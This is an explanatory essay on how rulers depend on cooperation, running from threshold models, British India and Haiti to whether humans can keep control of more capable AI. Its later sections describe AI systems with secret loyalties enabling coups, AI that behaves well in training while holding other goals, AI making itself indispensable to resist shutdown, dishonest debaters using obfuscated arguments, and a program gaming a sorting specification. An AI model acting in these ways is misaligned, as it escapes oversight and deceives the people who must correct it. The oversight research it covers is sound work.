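Subordinates don't have to be disloyal for this to happen. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments in which people passed messages along a chain. In one, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Reports travelling up the hierarchy are distorted in the same way, so a ruler may not find out that people are ignoring an order.

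Giving each supervisor more subordinates reduces the number of layers. If each had 100, 4.24 layers would be enough, and 64% of the ruler's intentions would survive at 90% compliance per layer. But each supervisor would have a tenth as much time for each subordinate as with ten. If compliance fell below 81% per layer as a result, the ruler would be worse off than with ten subordinates per supervisor.

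Having 41% of their intentions carried out may be plenty for a ruler who wants only taxes and no rebellion, but it is much too little for one who wants to direct everybody's daily life. A hierarchy that reached all 300 million people would also need about 33 million supervisors, or one person in ten. No government can afford to employ that many, so governments leave most people to follow the law with little supervision.

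Williamson's model describes small losses that build up steadily, but it doesn't cover mutiny. Each of the ruler's ten direct subordinates commands a tenth of the country, so one who rebels might take 30 million people along. The ruler can dismiss a rebel only if the other subordinates still obey, so they too have to guess what everyone else will do.

### Coordination and hidden opposition

People often join a revolt only when enough others have joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must join before that person does. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

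If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

In general, if $r(t)$ is the share of people rioting at time $t$ and $F(x)$ is the share whose thresholds are no higher than $x$, then

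$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the formula gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, practically everyone riots. An observer could know the average opinion exactly and still have no idea which would happen.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, adds that people hide what they think. Supporting the winning side in public brings approval and safety, while supporting the side one privately prefers brings self-respect. Suppose that backing a side earns 10 points multiplied by its share of public support, and that speaking one's mind earns up to 8 more. Let $S$ be the share of people who openly oppose the government. Someone who hates the government will join them when

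$$10S + 8 > 10(1-S), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad S > 0.1$$

By the same calculation, someone who is evenly torn will join when open opposition passes 50%, and a sincere supporter of the government will join when it passes 90%. Imagine a country where 60% hate the government, 35% are torn and 5% support it. If nobody speaks out, the government appears to have everyone's support. But if some accident pushes open opposition just past 10%, the people who hate the government will join, followed by those who are torn and then the sincere supporters.

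Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even people with every reason to foresee them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Being cleverer would not have helped the CIA or Khomeini much, because the facts they needed were hidden in millions of people's heads.

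Threshold models also show where a ruler can intervene. Arresting the one person with a threshold of 1 stops Granovetter's riot. Banning meetings and censoring news can keep open opposition below the 10% at which people in the example would start to join it. But thresholds are hard to measure before the event, so the models are much better at explaining revolts than at predicting them. People also don't always behave as they do in the models. Jehiel and Leduc cite a 2019 study by Cantoni and colleagues as evidence that some people are less likely to protest when they expect others to turn out, presumably because they feel less needed.

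### British India

British rule in India is probably the best-known case of a few people governing many. India had about 389 million people in 1941, roughly a quarter of them in states ruled by their own princes. The Indian Civil Service ran the rest of the country. It had 560 European and 629 Indian members at the start of 1943, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. There was about one European member for every half a million people under direct British rule.

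| Group | Europeans | Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, early 1857 (estimates vary) | 40,000–50,000 | 230,000–310,000 |
| Indian Civil Service, January 1943 | 560 | 629 |
| Senior police service, January 1943 | 373 | 203 |
| Civil officials of all ranks, March 1946 | 2,000–3,000 | Nearly 500,000 |

So few Europeans could govern the country because more than 99% of the officials were Indian, as the last row, from Hansard (1946), shows. Creagh Coen's *The Indian Political Service* describes a small number of officers above a vast body of assistants and clerks, with a gulf in status between the two. If each official had ten subordinates, 5.7 layers would be enough to reach 500,000 officials, and with 90% compliance at each layer, about 55% of the government's intentions would get that far. The hierarchy stopped far above the ordinary villager, and landlords and village headmen did much of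 the governing below it.

Indians also paid for the system. The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain until 1858, used taxes from the land it controlled to hire Indian soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Unlike Cortés, who relied on allies with their own armies, the Company trained and paid most of the soldiers who fought for it. Mohandas Gandhi argued in 1909 that the English held India because Indians had given it to them, a claim close to Hume's view of government in general.

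In 1857 many of the soldiers stopped cooperating. At Meerut, north-east of Delhi, 85 cavalrymen refused to use cartridges that they believed were greased with animal fat offensive to Hindus and Muslims. The army sentenced most of them to ten years' hard labour and chained them in front of their comrades. The threat of punishing the first offenders was supposed to deter everyone else, but the garrison's Indian regiments mutinied the next day, 10 May, freed the prisoners and marched to Delhi.

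Most of the Company's Bengal Army then mutinied or was disarmed by British officers who no longer trusted it. Britain had roughly one soldier in India for every 5,000 people, so a nationwide uprising would presumably have ended its rule. But the regiments mutinied at different times over several months. Officers in Lahore learned of the Meerut mutiny by telegraph and disarmed their own Indian regiments on 13 May, before most of the soldiers knew what had happened. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay stayed almost entirely loyal. Many princes helped the British, as did Nepal and thousands of new recruits from Punjab, which the Company had annexed only eight years earlier.

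The British took about a year and a half to suppress the rebellion, and about 6,000 of them died. Estimates of Indian deaths, including those from famine and disease, reach 800,000 or more. Afterwards Britain abolished Company rule, aimed for at least one British soldier to every two or three Indian soldiers, and kept most of the artillery in British hands. This made the government less dependent on Indian cooperation in the army, but not in offices, courts and police stations.

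British rule survived another mass revolt in August 1942, when Gandhi's Congress party demanded that Britain leave at once. The government arrested the party's leaders within hours and used dozens of army battalions to put down the unrest that followed. Most Indian soldiers, policemen and officials kept obeying orders.

That obedience looked much less certain after the war. In February 1946 a mutiny spread to about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy. Later that year the viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that the British could not govern the whole of India for more than about another 18 months. The number of European officials was also falling, and by March 1947 about 1,600 remained in the senior civil services (Hansard, 1947). In June, two months before Britain left, the Indian Army still had 22,466 British officers and soldiers (Hansard, 1947) out of about 400,000 men.

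Historians give many other reasons for the withdrawal, including Britain's wartime debts, American pressure and Congress's success in elections. Potter, in *Manpower Shortage and the End of Colonialism* (1973), wrote that no acceptable theory explained why European states gave up their colonies after the Second World War, and examined the shortage of officials in India as a case. Indians' withdrawal of cooperation is only part of the explanation, but nobody had to defeat the British army before Britain left. It left once its leaders expected they could no longer rely on the people who ran the country for them.

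### Saint-Domingue

White rule collapsed in Saint-Domingue, the French sugar colony that became independent as Haiti on 1 January 1804, even though white people made up a far larger share of the population there than the British ever did in India. Around 1789 the colony had roughly 500,000 enslaved people, 30,000 to 40,000 white people and nearly as many free people of African or mixed descent. There was about one white person for every 15 enslaved people.

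The planters relied on terror, and they gave enslaved people hardly anything Hume would have called an opinion of interest. They also relied on delegation. Enslaved drivers directed field work, and coachmen carried messages between plantations. In August 1791 about 200 people, many of them drivers and other trusted slaves, met in the north of the colony and planned a rising. Because of the planters' chain of command, the rebels had leaders who knew each other and could bring whole work gangs with them.

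The revolt began on the night of 22 August. It spread to many plantations within days, so the planters couldn't deal with one plantation at a time. By some estimates, 100,000 people had joined within weeks. The free population was too divided to respond well. White colonists were fighting each other over the French Revolution, and free people of colour were fighting for the political rights that white colonists denied them. In 1793, when France was at war with Spain and Britain, French officials in the colony abolished slavery, partly to win the former slaves' support.

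Napoleon tried to regain control of the colony in 1802 with an expedition that eventually included at least 30,000 soldiers. It succeeded at first, largely because several generals of the colony's Black army joined it. The French then seized the army's leader, Toussaint Louverture, and deported him, but this did not paralyse the resistance the way capturing one man had in Peru. When news came that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its colonies, the generals changed sides again. Yellow fever killed most of the French soldiers and was a major cause of their defeat, but it doesn't explain the rising of 1791 or why so many people who had served the French turned against them.

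### The record of civil resistance

India and Saint-Domingue are only two cases, and others could suggest a different conclusion. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

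Their explanation begins with the larger size of nonviolent campaigns, which averaged about 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for violent ones, because far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army. A large and varied crowd also includes friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, which makes those soldiers and officials less willing to use force. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers refused to attack crowds that had gathered to protect mutinous troops. Enough of the army stopped obeying President Ferdinand Marcos that the crowds didn't have to defeat it, and he fled within days.

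The comparison has weaknesses. People may choose nonviolence where the government is already weak, and violence where everything else has failed. The data also include only campaigns that grew large enough to count as major, which leaves out those that a government stopped early, where deterrence works best.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This became known as the 3.5% rule. In India in 1941, 3.5% of the population was nearly 14 million people. But the rule describes past campaigns and doesn't show that reaching 3.5% caused them to succeed. Many people join a movement because it already looks likely to win, as threshold models predict. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

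In 2020 Chenoweth reported two exceptions. A revolt in Brunei failed in 1962 although about 4% of the population took part, and one in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6% did. Both countries were small monarchies with oil revenue. British forces crushed the revolt in Brunei, and troops from Saudi Arabia and its neighbours entered Bahrain to support a government that already employed many foreigners in its police and army. These rulers could survive a loss of cooperation at home because they had foreign forces to fight for them and oil revenue to fund their governments.

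Civil resistance has also become less successful. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, although violent ones did even worse. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s, and governments had learned from earlier revolutions how to divide movements and keep their own forces loyal.

### Whose cooperation a ruler needs

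Rulers need a great many people to cooperate, even if they can do without the goodwill of most. Deterrence requires informers to identify offenders, police to arrest them, and jailers to hold them. Delegation requires officials who carry out most of their orders. Keeping opposition hidden requires ordinary people to keep praising the government in public and to shun or report those who don't. In India the government needed the work of about half a million officials and hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and the taxes of nearly everyone else.

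This dependence limits what rulers can do. A general who orders a massacre has to consider whether the soldiers will shoot. A government that ruins its farmers and merchants loses income. Even military coups need cooperation, although not always from many people. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

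### If AI replaces soldiers and officials

AI could remove much of this dependence by doing the work of the people who might refuse. 80,000 Hours points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. Running Amazon, for instance, takes 1.5 million people. Whoever is in charge has to convince those people that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce might not have to convince anyone.

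The guide describes three ways in which a small group could gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup. A government might build the systems to obey one official rather than the law. Developers might give the systems a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later AIs they help build. Or a group with much better hacking skills than anyone else could break into many of the systems at once. The danger depends on armies letting AI systems use a great deal of force on their own. 80,000 Hours hopes armies will be careful about this, but worries that fear of a rival could rush them.

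Money would matter as well as force. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because such people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the government's income, that reason would largely disappear. Citizens would still have votes, but a general strike would put much less pressure on the government if machines did the work. Bahrain and Brunei had already partly reduced their dependence on citizens by using oil revenue in place of taxes and foreign soldiers in place of local ones.

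AI would change deterrence, delegation and coordination. In the example of 1,000 people who revolt at the same moment, the government had to be able to punish more than 300 of them. With a million people, it would have to be able to punish more than 300,000, which takes a huge police force today but might take only machines in future. AI could also read everyone's messages and find the person with a threshold of 1 before anyone broke a window. And copies of one AI could carry orders directly to every official or citizen, which could cut nine layers of hierarchy to one or two.

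But copies share the same faults, so one successful hack could turn an army of them against the ruler at once. Human subordinates rarely all disobey at the same time, because they have different loyalties and different thresholds for disobeying.

People disagree about what a ruler who no longer needed anyone would do. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that such a ruler would need neither human labour nor loyalty. But it argues that rulers have usually caused suffering through greed, ignorance or fear of rivals rather than cruelty. Someone with absolute security, unlimited wealth and an honest superintelligent adviser would lack all three, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The essay puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99% if one powerful person gained lasting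 control of such an AI, though it admits that its estimates are guesses.

A weakness of this argument is that no ruler in history has been that secure, as the essay itself says. It also says that rulers have treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty. If so, a ruler who needed nobody would lose the usual reason for treating people well, and their treatment would depend on the ruler's character. The people most likely to win a struggle for absolute power may not be the kindest. The essay says this risk is still better than letting many people each have an AI that could invent new weapons, since one of them might use it to cause enormous destruction.

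None of this has to happen. 80,000 Hours mentions several trends that could keep power spread out, including strong competition between AI companies, widespread access to good models, and AI that helps citizens follow what their governments are doing. In Kuran's model, a trustworthy way to measure private opinion would make it much harder for an unpopular government to look popular. The change would also take time. Until machines could build the robots, maintain the power stations and mine the metals, a ruler would still need people to do that work, and those people could refuse.

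Hume's emperor had to keep the loyalty of his guards because they could kill him, and Roman guards did kill several emperors. A ruler who replaced all his guards, officials and advisers with AI systems would still hold power only as long as those systems obeyed, and would have no human supporters to turn to if they stopped.

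## Whether less intelligent overseers can govern more intelligent machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the only example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he said this at a conference in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He wants developers to stop trying to dominate it and to give it "maternal instincts" instead. The newsletter The Ruffian quotes an earlier version of the claim, in which he knew of no examples.

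A baby is an odd example of control. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but she takes away the coin it is trying to swallow. She looks after it because she wants to, and it can hardly make her do anything against her wishes. Hinton is in effect proposing that people give up control and rely on the AI's goodwill.

Readers who wrote to the Guardian in January 2025 answered Hinton with other examples from slavery and political oppression. The philosopher Epictetus was a slave in Rome, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked on bombers for Stalin's government as a prisoner. Experts also often work for less expert employers. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave orders to some of the best physicists in the world.

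These cases refute Hinton's claim as he worded it, but none involves a gap as large as the one he fears. Slaves as a group were no more intelligent than their masters, and the most gifted were still within the human range. Stalin couldn't design an aircraft, but he could see whether one flew, and he had other designers to ask. An employer who knows less than an expert about one subject is usually just as good at noticing excuses.

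AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a comparison by Ajeya Cotra in which the gap is much larger. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no adult ally to help him choose. Many adults apply because the prize is large. The boy can hold interviews, set trial tasks and ask for references, but a swindler can do well at all of these. He therefore can't tell whom to trust, even though he has the legal authority to hire and fire.

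Henry VI became king of England in 1422 at nine months old, and a council governed for him until he was about 16. He kept his crown partly because the adults around him watched each other, and none of them could take it without fighting the rest. Although he didn't govern anyone in those years, his case suggests that a much less able party can keep its position if the abler ones are rivals and enforce its rights against each other.

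Even something with no intelligence can control an animal. The rabies virus makes dogs bite, which spreads the virus. Like the baby, it succeeds because evolution gave it a way to influence the other party's behavior from the inside. People can influence AI in a similar way because they train it. But evolution had millions of years to get this right, and failed countless times along the way.

AI Impacts counters that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, but it has never taken power from its owners. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't make a machine disobedient. It is weaker evidence about an AI that pursues goals in the world, because its owner has to judge actions that are much harder to score than a chess game.

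### What people hold over AI

The simplest way to control a more intelligent machine is to switch off its power, an option Turing mentioned in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture of 15 May 1951. The lecture mainly defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. There were only a handful of computers in the world at the time, and turning one off would have inconvenienced a few scientists.

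People still own the power stations and data centres that AI depends on, so they still have this leverage.

The law gives people further leverage. An AI can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it needs a person or company to act for it, and a court can punish that person or company. However, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might evade the state or manipulate the people who enforce its rules. Deterrence helps a few people govern many, but it works only on those who mind the punishment, so a fine wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care about its company's money.

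Legal authority over the companies is also weaker than it sounds. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), outsiders can question most AI laboratories, warn them or publish criticism, but cannot stop them from doing anything. The paper compares this with banking, where supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only when legislators passed laws.

Luuk is more optimistic about institutions. He argues that even if an AI could talk people into helping it, it would have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints before it gained decisive control. A persuaded engineer can hand over one power station, but not the national grid. If large payments need two signatures, the AI has to deceive two people. Luuk concedes that these defences fail against an AI that gets around them before anyone responds, then acts as soon as it gains control.

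Training may be the most powerful means of control. Employers have to take workers with the desires they already have, whereas AI developers can try to shape their systems' goals. If they succeeded completely, they would hardly need the other means of control. But like Cotra's heir, they have to judge their success mostly by behavior, and an AI with the intended goals may behave the same way throughout training as one that only acts as if it has them.

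### How the leverage wears away

Leverage is useful only if its owner can afford to use it. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI is dangerous, $H$ the harm it would do if it were, and $C$ the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile when

$$pH > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If shutting down an AI would do a thousandth of the harm the AI might cause, a suspicion of just over 0.1% is enough to justify shutting it down. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers come to depend on the AI, and shutting it down would do half as much harm as the AI might, people would have to be more than 50% sure that it would cause that harm. They would then be like the man with the key to the sluice gate, who couldn't close it without cutting off the water to his own field.

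*Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) calls the idea of turning the computers off wishful thinking, because if all the world's computers stopped now, "you will probably not be alive in a month." But people could for now shut down only the AI data centres and keep the computers that control water pumps, which mostly don't run advanced AI. Such a selective shutdown gets harder as companies put AI into other systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the 1995 manifesto of the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, which predicts that people will drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". This drift could happen without any plot by the machines, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that an especially shrewd AI might deliberately make itself essential to power grids, financial systems or people's private lives.

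Speed is the main theme of *Control Inversion*, a 2025 paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its online summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power from people rather than give it to them. Aguirre lists five things that meaningful control requires:

- people can understand the system;
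- they can change its goals;
- they can set limits on its behaviour;
- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

He illustrates the difficulty with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. A one-hour meeting with her delays a decision by more than a week of company time. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well, but they develop procedures for getting around her because they can't wait. She keeps her title, but others make more and more of the decisions. A factor of 50 is within the range Amodei expects for AI, which is 10 to 100 times human speed.

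Company boards are a somewhat reassuring example, because they can dismiss a chief executive even though they may meet only a few times a year and know far less than the managers. They don't need to follow each decision if they can judge the results. But they have help in judging them from auditors, courts and rival managers, who all work at about the same speed as the company. A board would find it much harder to judge results if its helpers were also 50 times slower than the company.

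The same problem affects whole societies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happen while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the normal waking time to understand each invention and decide how to respond. Elections and court cases also run on fixed schedules that faster technology doesn't shorten.

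People could slow the machines down by insisting on approving their work, but competition discourages this. Suppose an AI takes an hour to do a job and a person takes another hour to check it. A company that checks needs twice as long as a rival that doesn't. If the AI becomes ten times faster but the check still takes an hour, the job takes 6 minutes without the check and 66 minutes with it, so the company that checks needs eleven times as long. *Who Can Say No?* makes the related point that skipping checks is a choice developers make because they are in a race.

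Competition can also erode human influence without any AI seeking power. A passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes machines becoming more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Each employer or customer who chooses the machine has a good reason, and nobody decides that people should lose their influence. AI Impacts makes a similar argument, in which people hand over decisions wherever competence matters, until they control hardly any of the decisions that shape the future.

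None of this makes the loss of control certain. A government could require every company in its country to make the same checks, which would remove the advantage of skipping them over domestic competitors, but not over foreign ones. Hospitals could keep a second AI system from a different developer ready to take over, which would lower $C$. Aguirre doesn't recommend policies in *Control Inversion*, though he had already argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should "close the gates" to superintelligence and build other things instead.

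### Checking an answer without being able to find it

The best mathematical reason for hope is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if each prime is tried in turn. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. If this were true of everything an AI did, its overseers wouldn't have to be as clever as the AI.

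In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a striking example. A matrix is a square table of numbers. To multiply matrix $A$ by matrix $B$, one combines each row of $A$ with each column of $B$, multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results. Suppose a machine has to multiply these two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

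The top left number of the answer is $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7 = 19$. The machine replies with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

in which the last number is wrong, since $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 8 = 50$. The checker doesn't know this and doesn't want to redo the multiplication. Instead, the checker tosses a coin twice to get a column $r$ of zeros and ones, multiplies $B$ by $r$, and then multiplies $A$ by the result. If $C$ is right, this must equal $C$ times $r$.

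Suppose the tosses give 0 and 1. Then $B$ times $r$ is the second column of $B$, which is 6 and 8. Multiplying $A$ by this column gives $1 \times 6 + 2 \times 8 = 22$ and $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 8 = 50$. But $C$ times $r$ is 22 and 51, so the checker rejects $C$. The table shows all four possible outcomes.

| Tosses | $A$ times ($B$ times $r$) | $C$ times $r$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Accept |
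| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Accept |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Reject |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Reject |

The test never rejects a correct answer, and it catches any wrong one at least half the time. If a number in $C$ is wrong, changing the coin for its column changes the difference between the two results in that number's row, whatever the other coins show. The difference therefore can't be zero for both heads and tails, so at least one side of the coin exposes the error. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 separate tests is at most $(1/2)^{20}$, which is less than one in a million.

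The test saves nothing for tables this small. But when the tables have 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying takes $10{,}000^3 = 10^{12}$ multiplications. One test takes about $3 \times 10{,}000^2$, so 20 tests take 6 billion, about 170 times fewer. The test is also quicker than any of the faster methods of multiplying.

The chance of catching an error in the table also doesn't depend on how clever the machine is, as long as the machine has to give its answer before the coins are tossed and can't predict or influence them.

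### Questioning a much stronger machine

Freivalds' checker takes an answer and tests it without further help. In the 1980s computer scientists worked out what a checker could do if it could also question the party that gave the answer. Beame's lecture notes describe an all-powerful prover trying to convince a verifier that has limited time. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, but it can toss coins and ask questions that the prover can't predict.

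One technique, the sum-check protocol, checks long sums. In this example, all arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 101. The formula $g(x,y) = 2x + 3y + xy$ takes the values 0, 3, 2 and 6 when $x$ and $y$ are each set to 0 or 1, so the total is 11. Suppose the prover claims it is 12.

1. The verifier asks for a formula that gives, for each $x$, the sum over both values of $y$. The true formula is $5x + 3$, whose values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 11. The prover needs them to add up to 12, so it has to send a false one, such as $6x + 3$.
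2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for $x$, say 7. The false formula gives 45, and the true one would give 38. The prover now has to defend 45.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in $y$ with $x$ fixed at 7. The true one is $10y + 14$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. The prover needs 45, so it sends another false one, such as $17y + 14$.
4. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 4. The false formula gives 82. The verifier works out $g(7,4) = 14 + 12 + 28 = 54$ and catches the prover.

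Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. In each round, a lying prover therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance that the verifier picks the point where the false formula agrees with the true one. Otherwise, the prover has to give another false formula to support the last one, until the verifier can check the final number directly.

A sum with 100 variables would have $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to add up one by one. To check the sum, the verifier would need 100 rounds and one direct calculation, as *LFKN92 Sumcheck* explains for formulas of this kind. If the arithmetic wrapped around at a 40-digit prime, a lying prover would escape detection with probability below one in $10^{37}$.

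With refinements, the method covers PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about games belong to this class, such as whether White can force a win. White can do so if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until White wins. *Lecture Notes 22* sketches how to turn such a statement into arithmetic by replacing "there is" with a sum and "for every" with a product. Repeated multiplication turns the straight lines into much more complicated curves, so the full proof needs extra steps to keep them simple.

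The resulting theorem, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs), means that a quick verifier can reliably check an untrusted prover's answer to any PSPACE problem, and to no others. A gap in ability therefore doesn't by itself make checking impossible, even when the prover has unlimited computing power.

However, the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to govern AI. Even an honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation to answer the questions, and real AIs have limited computing power. The problem also has to be stated in exact mathematical terms, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like "Is this economic plan good for people?"

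### Setting one AI against another

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed applying a similar idea to ordinary questions. Two AIs, each trained to win, give answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports, because each AI has a reason to point out whatever the other has left out.

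A mathematical example shows how this saves the judge work. Suppose one AI claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It has to say how many are in each half, and the numbers have to add up to seven, so it says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Its opponent disputes the second count. The first AI then has to divide that half in the same way, and after four divisions in all it is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, 100 divisions would be enough.

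In a debate between two AIs that both play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any PSPACE question. A judge who examines only one AI's argument can settle only NP questions, whose answers come with a proof that can be checked quickly. Unlike an interactive proof, debate needs no special algebra, because the second AI finds any lie the first one tells. Irving and colleagues stress that the mathematics is only an analogy for debates in ordinary language.

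Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each picture. When two AIs arguing for different answers chose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The program could rely on the pixels it saw because the AIs could choose which ones to show but couldn't alter them. The researchers note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin stays hidden.

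The proposal's central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." According to the proposal, only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. The assumption often fails among people, since a false rumour takes a few seconds to invent and may take a journalist a week to disprove. In a debate, both sides can make only a limited number of statements, and the refuter has to be able to find the flaw.

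The original mathematics also assumed that the honest AI could take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents new protocols in which the honest AI needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest AI that uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AIs whose behaviour is partly random.

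A judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a method called cross-examination. One AI writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. If the calculation has $s$ elementary steps, the judge has to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, each of which is a single 0 or 1. For a billion steps, that is about 33. Thirty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three are its result and the two values that went into it. Someone could therefore check a billion-step calculation in a minute, provided that the second AI points to an error if there is one.

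A dishonest AI can exploit the judge's dependence on its opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and other researchers found in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest side can't find a short rebuttal, even though it knows the conclusion is false. For example, if an argument has 1,000 steps and each looks 99.9% certain, the chance that they are all right is only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. But the honest side can't say which step is wrong, and any step it challenges looks fine to the judge.

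Debate still has some experimental support. The paper that describes this problem also reports that judges who couldn't read a short story answered questions about it more accurately when the AIs had trained by debating copies of themselves. Such questions have answers in the text, so they are easier to settle than most policy questions. Irving, who later became chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence within about two to three years. He told Reed that the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

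### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics already has an example of people checking machine work they couldn't do themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which experts had tried to settle for more than twenty years. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so checking it took no expertise in the subject.

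A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't. The kernel is short enough for experts to read in full, and other people have written independent checkers that can examine the same proof. The result doesn't depend on whether a student, a professor or a deceptive AI wrote the proof, because the kernel checks only the steps.

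One advantage of formal proof checking over debate is that the checker doesn't rely on a second AI to find errors, so making a flawed proof too long or complicated for anyone to follow doesn't help it pass. Lean's kernel checks every step of a 1,000-step argument, including a faulty one that a human judge would have missed.

It can also check proofs about software. If an AI writes a program and proves that the program never reveals a password, the AI's owners can use it without trusting the AI. Overseers could refuse to run any program without such a proof. The AI would have to provide the proof, so they wouldn't need a general method for analysing every program, which the halting problem rules out.

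### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and for a proof that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The mistake is obvious here, but few people would notice a similar gap in an air traffic control specification hundreds of pages long.

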